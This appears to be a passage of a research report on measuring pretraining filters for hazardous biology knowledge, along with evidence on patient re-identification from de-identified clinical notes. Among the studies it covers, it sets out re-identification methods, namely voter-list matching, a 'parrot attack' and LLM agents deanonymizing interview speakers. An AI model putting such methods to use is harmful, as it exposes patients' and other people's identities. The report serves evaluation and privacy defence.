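Calling research hazardous takes considerable judgement, as US policy on "dual use research of concern" illustrates. Under the definition quoted in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, reviewers must decide whether they can reasonably anticipate that research will yield something others could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. Two careful biologists can disagree about how much modification is minor. Researchers have criticised the policy both for overlooking worrying work and for discouraging valuable work.

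The highest agreement figures in this area come from tests of what chatbots disclose. In *BioDisclose* (2026), two annotators independently rated 250 chatbot answers to risky biomedical questions on a four-level scale and agreed with a kappa of 0.932. The sample deliberately included both plain refusals and complete procedures, which are easy to tell apart. Deciding whether an answer sets out a procedure is also simpler than deciding whether a textbook page would help someone who already has ten other pages.

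*SciHazard* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.96 for ratings of how hazardous scientific questions are. This measures how well a committee of language models reproduced human experts' ratings, not how much the experts agreed with each other. Weighted kappa also gives partial credit when two ratings are close.

Open-ended judgements leave more room for disagreement. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which 78 specialists scored attack plans written with and without a model's help. At least four specialists scored each plan, and another joined whenever two scores differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale. This rule suggests that the researchers did not expect specialists to agree closely.

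None of these figures concerns whether a given document should be removed from the corpus, which is what a pretraining filter has to decide. The expert labels that O'Brien and colleagues used came from the WMDP team. The target papers included those behind the test questions, while the general biology papers came from a separate sample, from which the team had excluded papers containing certain keywords. The team's description of the labels doesn't report how often a second expert would have sorted the papers the same way. The keyword exclusion probably also removed many borderline papers, which are the hardest for a filter to classify and the ones experts would disagree about. Chen's team tested its filter on text written by language models, so its results can't supply the missing agreement rate.

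Until someone measures expert agreement on real documents, developers could at least report recall under more than one definition of the target. Suppose two biologists each mark 100 documents in a sample, and 80 of these are the same. A narrow definition counts the 80 documents that both marked, and a broad one counts the 120 that either marked. A filter that removes all 80 agreed documents and 10 of the 40 disputed ones has a recall of 100% on the narrow definition and 75% on the broad one. If the biologists had to agree on a single list first, the developer would publish only one figure, and readers couldn't tell how much it depended on the way the biologists resolved their disagreements.

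### How labels limit a recall figure

If a sample contains 100 target documents and annotators found 81 of them, a filter that removes exactly those 81 has a measured recall of 100% and a true recall of 81%. The two figures would match only if the filter caught the same share of the documents that the annotators missed. That is unlikely, because features that lead annotators to miss a document, such as unusual vocabulary, may lead the filter to miss it too.

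Wrong labels can also make a filter look worse than it is. *Customization scenarios for de-identification of clinical notes* examines 14 names that one system missed in the 2014 i2b2 test. One was an apostrophe and an "s" that the annotators had labelled as a name by mistake. Such mistakes hardly matter when recall is 80%, but they matter a lot when it is close to 100%. If 1% of the labelled targets are not really targets, a perfect filter will score 99%, and nobody can tell a filter with 98% recall from one with 99%.

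*ToxiFrench* goes a little too far in concluding that disagreement between its annotators limits any classifier on that data to about 90% agreement with the labels. A classifier trained on one annotator's labels could agree with those labels more than 90% of the time, but the extra agreement would come only from learning that person's opinions. The same would be true of a filter trained and tested on labels from a single group of biologists.

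Another weakness of the 98% recall figure for O'Brien's blocklist is the choice of test documents. The larger of the two test sets had 10,809 target documents. Of these, 2,444 were scientific papers and 7,338 were versions of papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles. The other 1,027 were ordinary web documents labelled by another language model. O'Brien and colleagues took all 1,027 from documents that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them.

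The published percentages fit this. Recall was 98.02% without the web documents and 98.21% with them, and both figures correspond to about 194 misses. So the 98% measures recall on scientific papers and rewritten papers. Web pages that explained a target topic with fewer than two of the listed terms could not have entered the test, even though these are the pages a blocklist would miss.

### Estimating what two annotators both missed

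Ecologists have long used a method called capture–recapture to count animals they can't see all at once. They catch some, mark them, release them, and later check how many of a second catch are already marked. The same reasoning works for annotators. Suppose one annotator finds 80 target items in a set of documents and another, working independently, finds 70, with 56 items appearing in both sets.

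The second annotator found 56 of the first one's 80 items, or 70%. If that is also the second annotator's recall on everything else, then the 70 items found are 70% of the total, and the total is 100. In general:

estimated total = (first count × second count) / number in common = (80 × 70) / 56 = 100

Together the two annotators found 80 + 70 − 56 = 94 different items, so an estimated six were missed by both.

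The estimate depends on the annotators missing items independently, and they usually don't. Suppose the documents also contain 20 items in a language that neither annotator reads. The true total is then 120, but the counts don't change, so the formula still gives 100. When annotators tend to miss the same items, the estimate is too low, and the counts don't reveal the error.

Douglass's doctors tended to miss the same identifiers. Each missed 19% on average, so if their misses had been independent, two doctors would both have missed about 3.6% (0.19 × 0.19) and three would all have missed about 0.7%. The real figures were 6% and 2%. The averages also allow a rough test of the formula. If two doctors each found 81% of the identifiers and together found 94%, about 68% must have been found by both. The formula would then have predicted that both doctors missed about 44 of the 1,776 known identifiers,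 when they actually missed about 107.

Combining searchers that work in different ways helps. Douglass and colleagues ran a program at the end that found about 36 identifiers the doctors had missed, or 2% of the total. If the program's usual recall of 85% also applied to these difficult cases, the doctors had missed about 42, and about six are still unlabelled. A filter developer could similarly compare experts with a keyword list, or a keyword list with a classifier trained on different documents. Two classifiers trained on the same labels would be a poor choice because they would probably miss the same things.

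Capture–recapture also assumes that everything the annotators find belongs to the target. Suppose each annotator in the first example had also marked ten items that the other would reject. The counts would be 90 and 80, still with 56 in common, and the estimated total would rise to about 129. Disagreement about what counts therefore raises the estimate, while a tendency to miss the same items lowers it, and the two errors could cancel out without anyone noticing. Annotators have to agree on a definition before they start counting. They can do this for identifiers by writing rules about cases such as Christmas and middle initials, but it may not be possible for hazardous biology.

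### Sampling the text that the filter kept

A more direct method is to read a random sample of the documents that the filter left in. Neamatullah and colleagues did this with their 1,836 new nursing notes. They gave about 130 notes to each of 14 reviewers and offered a financial reward to whoever found the most missed identifiers. The reviewers found about 27 per 100,000 words. The team expected 474 identifiers per 100,000 words before processing, so it estimated recall at 94.3%. But the division of the work suggests that only one person read each note. If these reviewers overlooked 19% of the remaining identifiers, as Douglass's doctors did on average, about 33 per 100,000 words actually remained and recall was about 93%.

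Identifiers are common enough for this to work, but reviewers looking for hazardous documents may find none. Such a result still gives an upper bound on the proportion of retained documents that are hazardous. If that proportion is p, a random sample of n retained documents contains no hazardous ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. Under this "rule of three", n documents without a hit give 95% confidence that the true proportion is below 3/n.

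A sample of 10,000 documents with no targets gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000. O'Brien's blocklist left about 375 million documents in the main corpus, so anywhere from zero to about 113,000 of them could be targets. If readers notice only 81% of the targets they see, the upper bound rises to about 139,000.

The recall this implies depends on how many target documents the filter removed. In the first section's illustration, the filter removed about four million at a prevalence of 1%, so at most 113,000 misses would mean a recall of at least 97%. At a prevalence of 1 in 100,000, it removed 4,018, so the same limit on misses would allow a recall anywhere from 3% to 100%, and the developer would have learned almost nothing about recall from reading 10,000 documents.

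Reading more documents lowers the bound only slowly. To bring it down to 1,000 documents, reviewers would have to read about 1.1 million without finding a target. At one minute per document, that would take one person about nine years full-time. A language model could read them much faster, but its own misses would add to the uncertainty.

### Enriched samples and planted documents

When targets are rare, researchers can use an enriched sample, which contains a larger share of targets or difficult cases than the material as a whole. A filter developer could sample extra documents from those that narrowly escaped removal, such as documents with one blocklisted term or a classifier score slightly below the threshold. The developer must then weight the results from each group by the group's size in the full material.

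For example, suppose 20 million (an invented number) of the 375 million retained documents contain exactly one listed term. Reviewers read 5,000 of these and find ten targets, which suggests about 40,000 targets in that group. They also read 5,000 of the other 355 million documents and find none. By the rule of three, there could still be as many as 213,000 targets in the larger group. Reviewers find misses in the enriched sample that the developer can learn from, but most of the uncertainty is still in the larger group, whose documents gave no reason for suspicion.

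The other approach is to plant known target documents in the corpus before filtering and count how many the filter removes. Because the developer knows which documents were planted, they can measure recall on them exactly, however rare the real targets are. If the filter removes all 300 planted documents, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on its miss rate for documents of that kind. A random sample of retained text would have to be enormous to establish the same bound.

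De-identification researchers have done something similar. Neamatullah and colleagues used a collection of notes in which people had added extra identifiers and difficult text, such as "Wilson's disease", to 99 notes. Of the collection's 1,779 identifiers, 211 were added. Missing a patient's name is the most serious kind of miss, and the additions raised the number of patients' names from 34, which was too few to say much about such misses, to 54.

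Planted documents test the filter only on the kinds of material someone thought to plant. If they are all scientific papers, the result applies only to scientific papers. If a language model writes them, they may differ too much from real ones, as Chen's team suspected of its synthetic text. Rewriting the same paper as a lecture and an exam, as O'Brien's team did, varies the style but keeps the content and probably many of the technical terms. It would be better to have people who haven't seen the filter choose real documents from a wide range of sources, including old forum posts and badly scanned books.

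Planting hazardous text also creates a risk, because any document the filter misses stays in the corpus. The developer can run the test on a copy of the corpus, or keep a list of the planted documents and delete any that remain before training. Proxy documents would be safer still, but the test would then measure recall only on the proxies.

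## How often do the leftovers let someone identify a patient?

Re-identification seems to be rare when hospitals share tables of data and follow HIPAA's rules. In one test of such records, researchers correctly identified 2 patients out of 15,000. Most of the identifiers that software misses in free text wouldn't identify anyone either. But a record with no names or numbers left can still fit only one person, and language models have recently become good at working out who that is.

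### Direct and indirect identifiers

A direct identifier, such as a full name or social security number, can reveal who someone is by itself. An indirect identifier, such as an age or an admission date, fits many people but can single one out when combined with other information. Someone trying to re-identify a patient can therefore look for a direct identifier the software missed, or match several indirect identifiers to another source that includes names. In *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) add that an attacker might reverse the code that replaces a patient's hospital number, but whether that works depends on the encryption, not on what the notes contain.

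Removing direct identifiers does nothing about matching. Meystre and colleagues warn for this reason that de-identified records are often far from anonymous.

Indirect identifiers quickly narrow a population. For example, suppose 20,000 people live in one ZIP code, half of them women, with birth dates spread evenly over 80 years.

| What someone knows about a resident | Residents who fit |
|---|---|
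| ZIP code | 20,000 |
| ZIP code and sex | 10,000 |
| ZIP code, sex and year of birth | 125 |
| ZIP code, sex and full date of birth | 0.34 on average |

An average of 0.34 means that most combinations fit nobody. Under these assumptions, about 71% of the residents would be unique, meaning that nobody else shares their combination. This is within the range of published estimates. *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* (Benitez and Malin, 2010) cites work suggesting that 63% to 87% of the US population is unique on these three facts.

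Clinical notes contain many more indirect identifiers than tables do. Ford and colleagues cite a patient who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift, and one who left prison on a particular date. A statistician can quantify the risk from a table by counting how many people share each combination of values. Ford and colleagues consider this impossible for free text, because nobody knows which facts a note contains until a person or a program has read it.

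### Matching records to a list of names

The best-known re-identification happened in Massachusetts in the 1990s. The Group Insurance Commission, which arranges health insurance for state employees, had released claims data on 135,000 patients. It had removed names and addresses but left in each patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched these to the Cambridge voter list and found the hospital record of the governor, William Weld. The list cost $20, according to El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2011) in *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*. The case profoundly influenced HIPAA's de-identification rules, according to Barth-Jones (2012) in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*. Safe Harbor now allows only one of the three facts Sweeney used, the patient's sex, to remain in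 full.

We can't infer from one governor how many other patients Sweeney could have identified. Because not everyone registers to vote, a record that matches only one voter may belong to a neighbour who isn't on the list. A guess about a governor is also easier to check than one about an ordinary patient.

Benitez and Malin used the 2000 census to estimate the risk for the whole population of each US state. They compared two kinds of data that HIPAA allows hospitals to share. In their model, Safe Harbor data include a patient's state, year of birth, sex and race. A "limited dataset" also includes the county and full date of birth, and the recipient must sign an agreement on how to use it. Benitez and Malin assumed the worst case, in which the attacker has a list of everyone's name and details in the state.

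The census reports ages but not birthdays, so they assumed that birthdays fall evenly across the year. If n people are alike in every other respect and there are b possible birthdays, the expected number who share theirs with nobody else in the group is:

n × (1 − 1/b)ⁿ⁻¹

Their example is a group of 200 Asian men aged 24 in one county. With 365 possible birthdays, about 116 of the men share theirs with no one else in the group. An attacker could also guess among men with the same birthday and would sometimes be right. Benitez and Malin's formula for total risk includes these correct guesses, and it implies that the attacker would correctly identify about 154 of the 200 men. If the records gave only the year of birth, the attacker would have to guess among all 200 and would get one right on average.

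Benitez and Malin estimated that 0.01% to 0.25% of a state's residents would be unique in Safe Harbor data, or 600 to 15,000 people in a state of six million. In a limited dataset, 10% to 60% would be unique. Matching against real voter lists would identify fewer people, and in some states none, because states differ in which details they release. The lists cost from nothing to $17,000 per person identified.

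These figures assume that the hospital removed every item on the Safe Harbor list. Even then, a few people remain identifiable, mainly those whose combination of age and race is unusual for their state.

### Why published success rates differ so much

El Emam and colleagues looked for every published attack on de-identified data up to October 2010. They found 14, of which six involved health data. The average success rate was 26% overall and 34% for health data, which makes re-identification look easy. The average hides enormous differences between the five health attacks that reported how many records they covered:

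| Records attacked | Patients correctly identified | Success rate | Met a HIPAA standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, from a cancer registry | 18 | 90% | No |
| 550 | about 435 | 79% | No |
| 3,510 | 1 | 0.03% | No |
| 135,000, from Massachusetts | 1 | 0.0007% | No |
| 15,000 | 2 | 0.013% | Yes |

The 34% is almost exactly the plain average of these five rates, so the attack on 20 records counts as much as the attack on 135,000. Dividing all the identified patients by all the records gives 0.3%. That isn't a good estimate of the risk either, because some attackers tried to identify as many people as they could, while others stopped after one. El Emam and colleagues put the 95% confidence interval for the health average at 0% to 74%.

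Of the six tests, only the one on 15,000 records gives evidence about properly de-identified health data. Kwok and Lafky carried it out for HHS on records that met the Safe Harbor standard, and they verified their matches. Because they had only two successes, the true rate for this kind of attack could plausibly be anywhere from 0.002% to 0.05%. It is still thousands of times lower than the rates in the two most successful attacks.

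Much of the difference comes from which facts the data contained. Voter lists and similar sources tend to include dates of birth and small geographical areas, which Safe Harbor removes. The cancer registry included five-digit ZIP codes and dates of diagnosis. American Medical News (2013) similarly noted that volunteers in the Personal Genome Project, a Harvard programme that Sweeney also studied, had submitted their own personal information, whereas HIPAA would have required a hospital to strip such details from records of ordinary care.

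The data in some famous cases outside medicine had even less protection. The internet company AOL published the searches of more than half a million users after replacing their user names with codes. Reporters from the *New York Times* identified one woman from her searches, which included her town and her own name.

Published attacks may also be unrepresentative. Failed attacks make less interesting papers, which would push the published average up, but criminals who succeed have no reason to publish. El Emam and colleagues repeat an anecdote about a banker who used loan applications to find out which patients in a cancer registry owed the bank money. Some apparent successes are also wrong. British researchers who matched census records to a household survey got 219 unique matches, but the review lists only eight as confirmed.

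El Emam and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too thin to show how well de-identification works. They have an interest in the question. In *Correction* (2015), they disclosed that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics and that all four of them did consulting work on de-identification. The success rates in the table come from other people's studies, but El Emam and colleagues decided which data counted as properly de-identified.

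### How much a missed identifier reveals

The studies of tables can't show what happens when software misses a name in a clinical note. The best evidence is still the review of the Yellow Card reports, in which an expert judged most of the 13 leaks harmless. Meldau and colleagues' examples include a pair of initials and a first name without a surname. However, the expert did not try to find the people.

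Ford and colleagues estimate the risk by multiplying three probabilities:

- the software misses an identifier
- an attacker recognises it as real
- the attacker can get access to the notes at all

They put the first at 1% to 3% for the best software and the other two close to zero. The last figure applies to the secure data environments used in the United Kingdom, where approved researchers work on the data holder's own computers and can't bring in other data without permission. Even if all three happened, the attacker might learn only that the patient's name is James.

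Ford and colleagues know of no patient harmed by the sharing of British health data. They also cite an American study of more than 90 million health records leaked or hacked between 2019 and 2021, which found no case of re-identification or harm. This is only partly reassuring, because a patient who loses a job or pays more for insurance may never learn why. One of the paper's authors also works for a company that provides a secure environment of this kind.

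Most misses, then, seem to harm no one, so a hospital that only counts them will overestimate the damage. Counting the documents that a pretraining filter misses may be misleading in the same way, because some of them could contain very little hazardous knowledge, while one or two could contain a great deal.

### Hiding in plain sight

If software replaces identifiers with blanks or asterisks, any name still in the note is obviously real. *Hiding in plain sight* (Carrell, Malin and colleagues, 2012) tried replacing identifiers with realistic invented ones. Kaiser Permanente's summary of the project gives the example of a note about a 64-year-old Mr Jones who has come with his son Doug. The software invented "Jones" and "64" but missed "Doug", the son's real name, and a reader has no obvious way to tell which details are real.

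In the pilot study, three people read 81 notes from cancer and family doctors and failed to recognise about 90% of the missed identifiers. Carrell and colleagues calculated that this could raise the effective recall of a good system above 99%. For example, a system with 94% recall misses 6% of identifiers, and if readers recognise a tenth of those, only 0.6% are exposed.

Attackers did better in a later test, in 2020, when four readers searched 200 documents from two healthcare organisations and found 27% of the missed identifiers on average. They found 45% of the missed organisation names, 23% of the patients' names and 9% of the ages. Readers who worked at the institution the notes came from found 32%, and outsiders found 22%. Only 37% of all the readers' guesses that an identifier was real were right.

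In a 2019 test called a parrot attack, an attacker used machine learning to look for real identifiers that the hospital's software had missed. The attacker received 800 notes containing a mixture of these and invented identifiers, and marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of the notes. The attacker then trained a model on the markings and ran it on the other half. The model had learned from much the same kind of text as the hospital's software, so it tended to miss the same things. If the model failed to mark a name that was plainly visible, the hospital's software had probably missed it too, and the name was probably real. The attacker found 211 of 310 missed identifiers (68%) this way, along with 191 false alarms.

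The table repeats Carrell's calculation with the results of the later tests.

| Attacker | Missed identifiers recognised | Effective recall if the software finds 94% | Effective recall if the software finds 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, if the software leaves blanks | 100% | 94% | 98% |
| Readers in the pilot | 10% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Readers in 2020 | 27% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| Trained model in 2019 | 68% | 95.9% | 98.6% |

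Hiding in plain sight still helps against the trained model, but much less than the pilot suggested, so Ford and colleagues are too optimistic when they put the chance of recognising a missed identifier close to zero. Their low estimate of the overall risk depends mostly on keeping attackers away from the notes.

A reader can also use the invented names to work out the real one. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (2025) points out that existing systems replace a name with the same invented one every time. If a note calls the patient Jones nine times and Miller once, the system probably missed Miller, which is the real name. Using a different invented name each time would avoid this but make the note less realistic. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* describes a system that replaces names in hospital notes with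 invented ones chosen to match the patient's gender but not their ethnicity. A name that doesn't fit the rest of the note could give a careful reader another clue.

### Language models and people with no name in the text

Hiding in plain sight does not protect a patient if the rest of the note has enough detail to identify them. Identifying someone from such details once required either a table with matching columns or a person willing to search for hours. A language model with web search can now read a text, pick out the unusual details and look for the person they fit.

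*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models can link anonymous accounts to real people or to other accounts. In one test, the models matched users of the technology forum Hacker News to their LinkedIn profiles. Across the tests, they found up to 68% of the correct matches, with 90% of their proposed matches being correct. The best method without a language model found almost none.

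Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, worked with interviews, which are closer to clinical notes. They started with 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had anonymised and published, in which professionals discussed how they use AI. Their models produced 43 matches (3.4%) that passed several rounds of checking. Nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, so Wen and Li couldn't tell how many of the 43 were right or how many people they had missed.

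The researchers therefore created 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had revealed their identity on a Reddit forum. They removed all personal names and other details that pointed directly to the speaker, such as the name of a company the speaker had founded. They also blocked search results from the forum. The five best of the 15 model set-ups each identified about 48% of the people. Even without web search, three models identified between 15% and 28% using only what they had learned in training. In six of the set-ups with search, 89% to 97% of the guesses that the models labelled as high-confidence were correct, so an attacker could ignore the rest.

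Wen and Li then tested several defences on 143 of the interviews in which at least one model had identified the speaker. Standard software for masking the names of people, places and organisations lowered the average success rate only from 75% to 62%, and at least one model still identified the speaker in 85% of the interviews. The software changed less than half a percent of the text, because ordinary wording identified people, such as a description of someone's job together with a project and the years they worked on it. Wen and Li also trained a small model to find the passages that earlier attacks had relied on. Deleting the passages it found, about 2.6% of the text, lowered the average success rate to 35%.

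These results barely affect the older estimates for tables. A record with only a state, a birth year, a sex and a race gives a language model nothing to search for, so Benitez and Malin's range of 0.01% to 0.25% still seems reasonable for such records, though it was never an estimate for free text. Ford and colleagues point out that none of the six health attacks in El Emam's review involved clinical notes. Software can now work through hundreds of texts, so it is no longer safe to assume, as Ford and colleagues did, that an attacker could use unusual details to identify only one patient at a time.

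Neither team tested clinical notes, so we don't know how often a language model could identify a patient from them. Wen and Li's artificial interviews don show that it could identify half of all patients, because the people in them had all put information about themselves online, and Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the general population. The 3.4% from real interviews may be closer, but those interviews were about work, and people's projects and publications are often on the web, while most hospital stays are not. The patients at greatest risk are probably those whose accident was in the news or who have written publicly about a rare disease.

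Whatever the rate is, it is probably rising. From the same 143 unmasked interviews, a model from April 2025 identified 42% of the speakers, and one from July 2026 identified 95%. A hospital can't take back notes it has already published, so an assessment that was right at release may soon be wrong.

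## What have filtered language models been shown not to know?

Filtering has removed between a third and a half of language models' accuracy above random guessing on multiple-choice tests of proxy knowledge, and nearly all of it on a harder test that doesn't list the possible answers. The size of the effect depends as much on the test as on the filter. The evidence comes mainly from three studies, all of models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

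### A blocklist, and models trained on what it left

O'Brien and colleagues pruned their blocklist in two steps. They first used the language model that had extracted the terms to classify whether each one, taken alone, was relevant to biological risk. They then kept only terms for which proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of occurrences in the expert-sorted papers. Many of the 6,178 terms that remained are common in ordinary biology, so the filter acted only on documents with at least two of them.

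The blocklist's recall of about 98% was measured on test papers from the same collection as the papers that supplied its terms. The two groups shared much of their vocabulary, so recall is probably lower on other material. The team did not measure recall on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They inferred that recall was high enough from how little the filtered models knew, so the tests of the models are better evidence than the blocklist's score.

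Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from English web pages, and the last 50 billion from a smaller collection with more science. One model trained on all of this text. The filtered models had less text, so they trained on some of it twice to reach the same total. The team stopped at 550 billion tokens because by then the unfiltered model answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Llama 3.1 8B, a public model of similar size, gets 72%, so the filters had less knowledge to remove than they would in a commercial model. A single run took about five days on 128 specialised chips, and the computing contract for all the pretraining was $476,000, which helps explain why such experiments are so rare.

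The "strong" filter deleted every document with two or more listed terms, which removed 9.36% of the documents in the final phase. The "weak" filter treated the web pages the same way, but in the final phase it used the classifier to decide which flagged documents to delete and removed about half as many.

WMDP was a poor test of what these models knew, because some of its questions are easy to answer without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% right. When the team showed three larger models the four options without the question, they scored between 50% and 55%. All three guessed the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly, so the team set those aside and kept the other 868 as "robust" questions.

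They also used a cloze test, in which the model never sees the options together. The researchers add each option to the question in turn, calculate the probability the model assigns to it, correct for length, and count the most probable option as the model's answer. This works for 1,076 of the questions.

Random guessing gives 25% on either test. On the robust questions, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the strongly filtered one 35.4%. On the cloze test, they scored 36.3% and 24.4%, so the filtered model did no better than guessing. The filtered models still scored below the unfiltered one when given prompts designed to draw out hidden knowledge, such as 16 solved questions placed before the real one.

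A filter might also lower scores by deleting practice questions, leaving the model unfamiliar with the multiple-choice format. To check this, the team trained the unfiltered and weakly filtered models on almost 99,000 additional multiple-choice questions screened with the blocklist. Both models improved by about two points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the filtered model's low score.

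The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, which changes a finished model to scramble its internal activity when a chosen subject comes up. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, and cloze scores slightly less. The main advantage of filtering is that it is harder to undo by adversarial fine-tuning.

### A better classifier that made a worse filter

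Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used their synthetic documents to choose among six classifiers. The first was a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and the second was a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what to flag. Two more compared how well an ordinary model and a model specialised in weapons content predicted a document, on the assumption that the specialised model would do better on harmful text. The fifth was based on words and word pairs and needed very little compute, and the sixth used a list of named items that warranted caution.

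For harmful test documents, the team used answers that a version of Claude without refusal training gave to WMDP questions. For harmless ones, they used answers to chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models that covers 57 subjects. The large model with written rules had the highest F-measure, 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second with 0.94.

The team used the small classifier to scan the corpus and tried adding either the list of names or the large model as a further check. The list made no consistent difference, and the trained model's WMDP score rose slightly when the large model was added, so the team went back to using the small classifier alone.

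Besides the mismatch between synthetic and real documents, Chen and colleagues suggest that harm may be too subtle to define in written rules, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn it from examples. The test was also easy, because both groups of documents were chatbot answers to exam questions. A lead of 0.02 in telling weapons questions from ordinary chemistry is weak evidence of how a classifier would handle a badly scanned manual or a forum thread.

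The way the team combined the classifiers, which they describe as a two-step classifier, may also matter. If the large model reviewed only what the small one had flagged, it could keep documents that would have been deleted but couldn't flag new ones, so it could only lower recall. This would explain a weaker effect but not a rise in the score, which may be chance. The team never filtered the corpus with the large model alone, so we don't know whether it would have done worse than the small one.

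The chosen filter lowered WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8% (±0.4 points each). The team describes the model only as medium-sized. They tried several thresholds and reported the result for one, which probably makes the filter look slightly better than it is. They also read samples of the flagged documents and agreed that they were harmful. This check supports the filter's precision but doesn't measure its recall, the share of harmful documents it catches.

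### The results on one scale

A fall of 2.9 points at Anthropic and one of 7.6 points in the O'Brien experiment are hard to compare, because the models started from different scores. Chen and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the above-chance accuracy disappears:

share removed = (unfiltered accuracy − filtered accuracy) / (unfiltered accuracy − 25%)

If a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, so its above-chance accuracy is proportional to k. On this assumption, Anthropic's filter would have lowered k from about 12% to 8%, and the strong O'Brien filter would have lowered it from 24% to 14% on the robust questions.

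| Filter and test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Above-chance accuracy removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, WMDP multiple choice | 33.7% | 30.8% | 33% |
| O'Brien and colleagues, strong filter, all WMDP biology questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 46% |
| Same filter, robust questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 42% |
| Same filter, cloze | 36.3% | 24.4% | all |
| Weak filter, robust questions | 43.0% | 34.0% | 50% |
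| Weak filter, cloze | 36.3% | 26.8% | 84% |

Small differences in the last column mean little. With 868 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the weak filter's apparent lead over the strong one on the robust questions could easily be due to chance. The O'Brien paper gives a second, slightly different pair of scores for the strong filter on these questions, which would make its share 47% instead of 42%. If Anthropic's margin of 0.4 points is a standard error, its share could be between about 22% and 44%. The table is therefore not good evidence that one team built a better filter than the other, especially since Anthropic's filter also had to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

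### Why the two tests disagree

The same model lost 42% of its above-chance accuracy on one test and all of it on the other.

One possible reason is that a model that doesn't know the answer can still use the listed options, by ruling out those that contradict general biology or favouring the one worded like a correct answer. The strongly filtered model still got 49% of the 405 guessable questions right. Some of this help probably remains in the robust set, because the team removed a question only if all three models guessed it. If about ten points of each model's score on the robust questions came from these skills, the filter would have removed everything else, and the results of the two tests would be consistent.

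The cloze test may also miss knowledge that a model has. Llama 3.1 8B gets 65% of the robust questions right but only 46% on the cloze test. A model can give a correct answer a lower probability than a wrong one if the wrong one uses more familiar wording. A model that scores 25% on the cloze test may therefore still have some of the knowledge.

The true share is probably between 42% and 100%, and these tests can't narrow it much further. A developer who wants to avoid false reassurance should quote the multiple-choice figure, since it is more likely to overstate what the model still knows. Neither test shows whether the model could help someone carry out a task, which also depends on planning, practical skill and finding information elsewhere.

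Filtering may also work only for factual knowledge. Other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text from a corpus, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. In the version of their paper published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the results conflict because knowledge differs from propensities, meaning tendencies such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. A filter can remove the small number of documents that a precise scientific fact comes from, but a model doesn't need any particular document to learn how to be rude.

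### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A filter that works on whole documents has to keep or delete each one entirely, even if only two sentences in a gardening document discuss poisoning. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth measuring, so they used medicine as a proxy for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving the rest of biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, physiology and virology as medicine, but not public health, psychology or healthcare policy.

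Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because few people would agree to label millions of single words. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. They picked out 600 medical features with the help of other language models. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule was meant to catch whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", rather than just "catheter".

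Running this procedure on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used it to train a small classifier. The classifier processes the text in both directions, because a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or computer security depending on the words on either side. They tried two ways of using its output. *Masking* leaves the medical tokens in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. *Removal* doesn't train the model to predict them either, and it replaces them with a blank marker.

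Medical text was spread widely through the corpus of educational web pages. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and in 37% more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. The document filter that Rathi and Radford built for comparison flagged 18% of documents, so at least 19% of documents were more than a tenth medical and stayed in. The filter also deleted a lot of other text, because about half of the tokens in the flagged documents weren't medical.

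The document classifier nevertheless had the higher F-measure, 0.94 to the token classifier's 0.89. These scores aren't comparable, because one measures agreement with document labels and the other with token labels. Among token classifiers scored on the same labels, those with better scores made better filters. A classifier's score can therefore help a developer choose between similar filters, but not between filters that delete different units of text or, as Anthropic found, between classifiers tested on unrealistic text.

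### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

Rathi and Radford compared the two methods by their *compute slowdown*. They first measured each filtered model's loss on medical articles, which is a number for how badly it predicts the text. Loss falls steadily as developers spend more computation on training. Suppose a filtered model trained with an amount of computation C reaches a certain loss, and an unfiltered model would need only the smaller amount B to reach the same loss. Then:

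compute slowdown = C / B

The largest models had 1.8 billion weights. At that size, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation, a slowdown of over 7,000 times. Document filtering caused a slowdown of about 30 times. Both slowdowns increased with model size.

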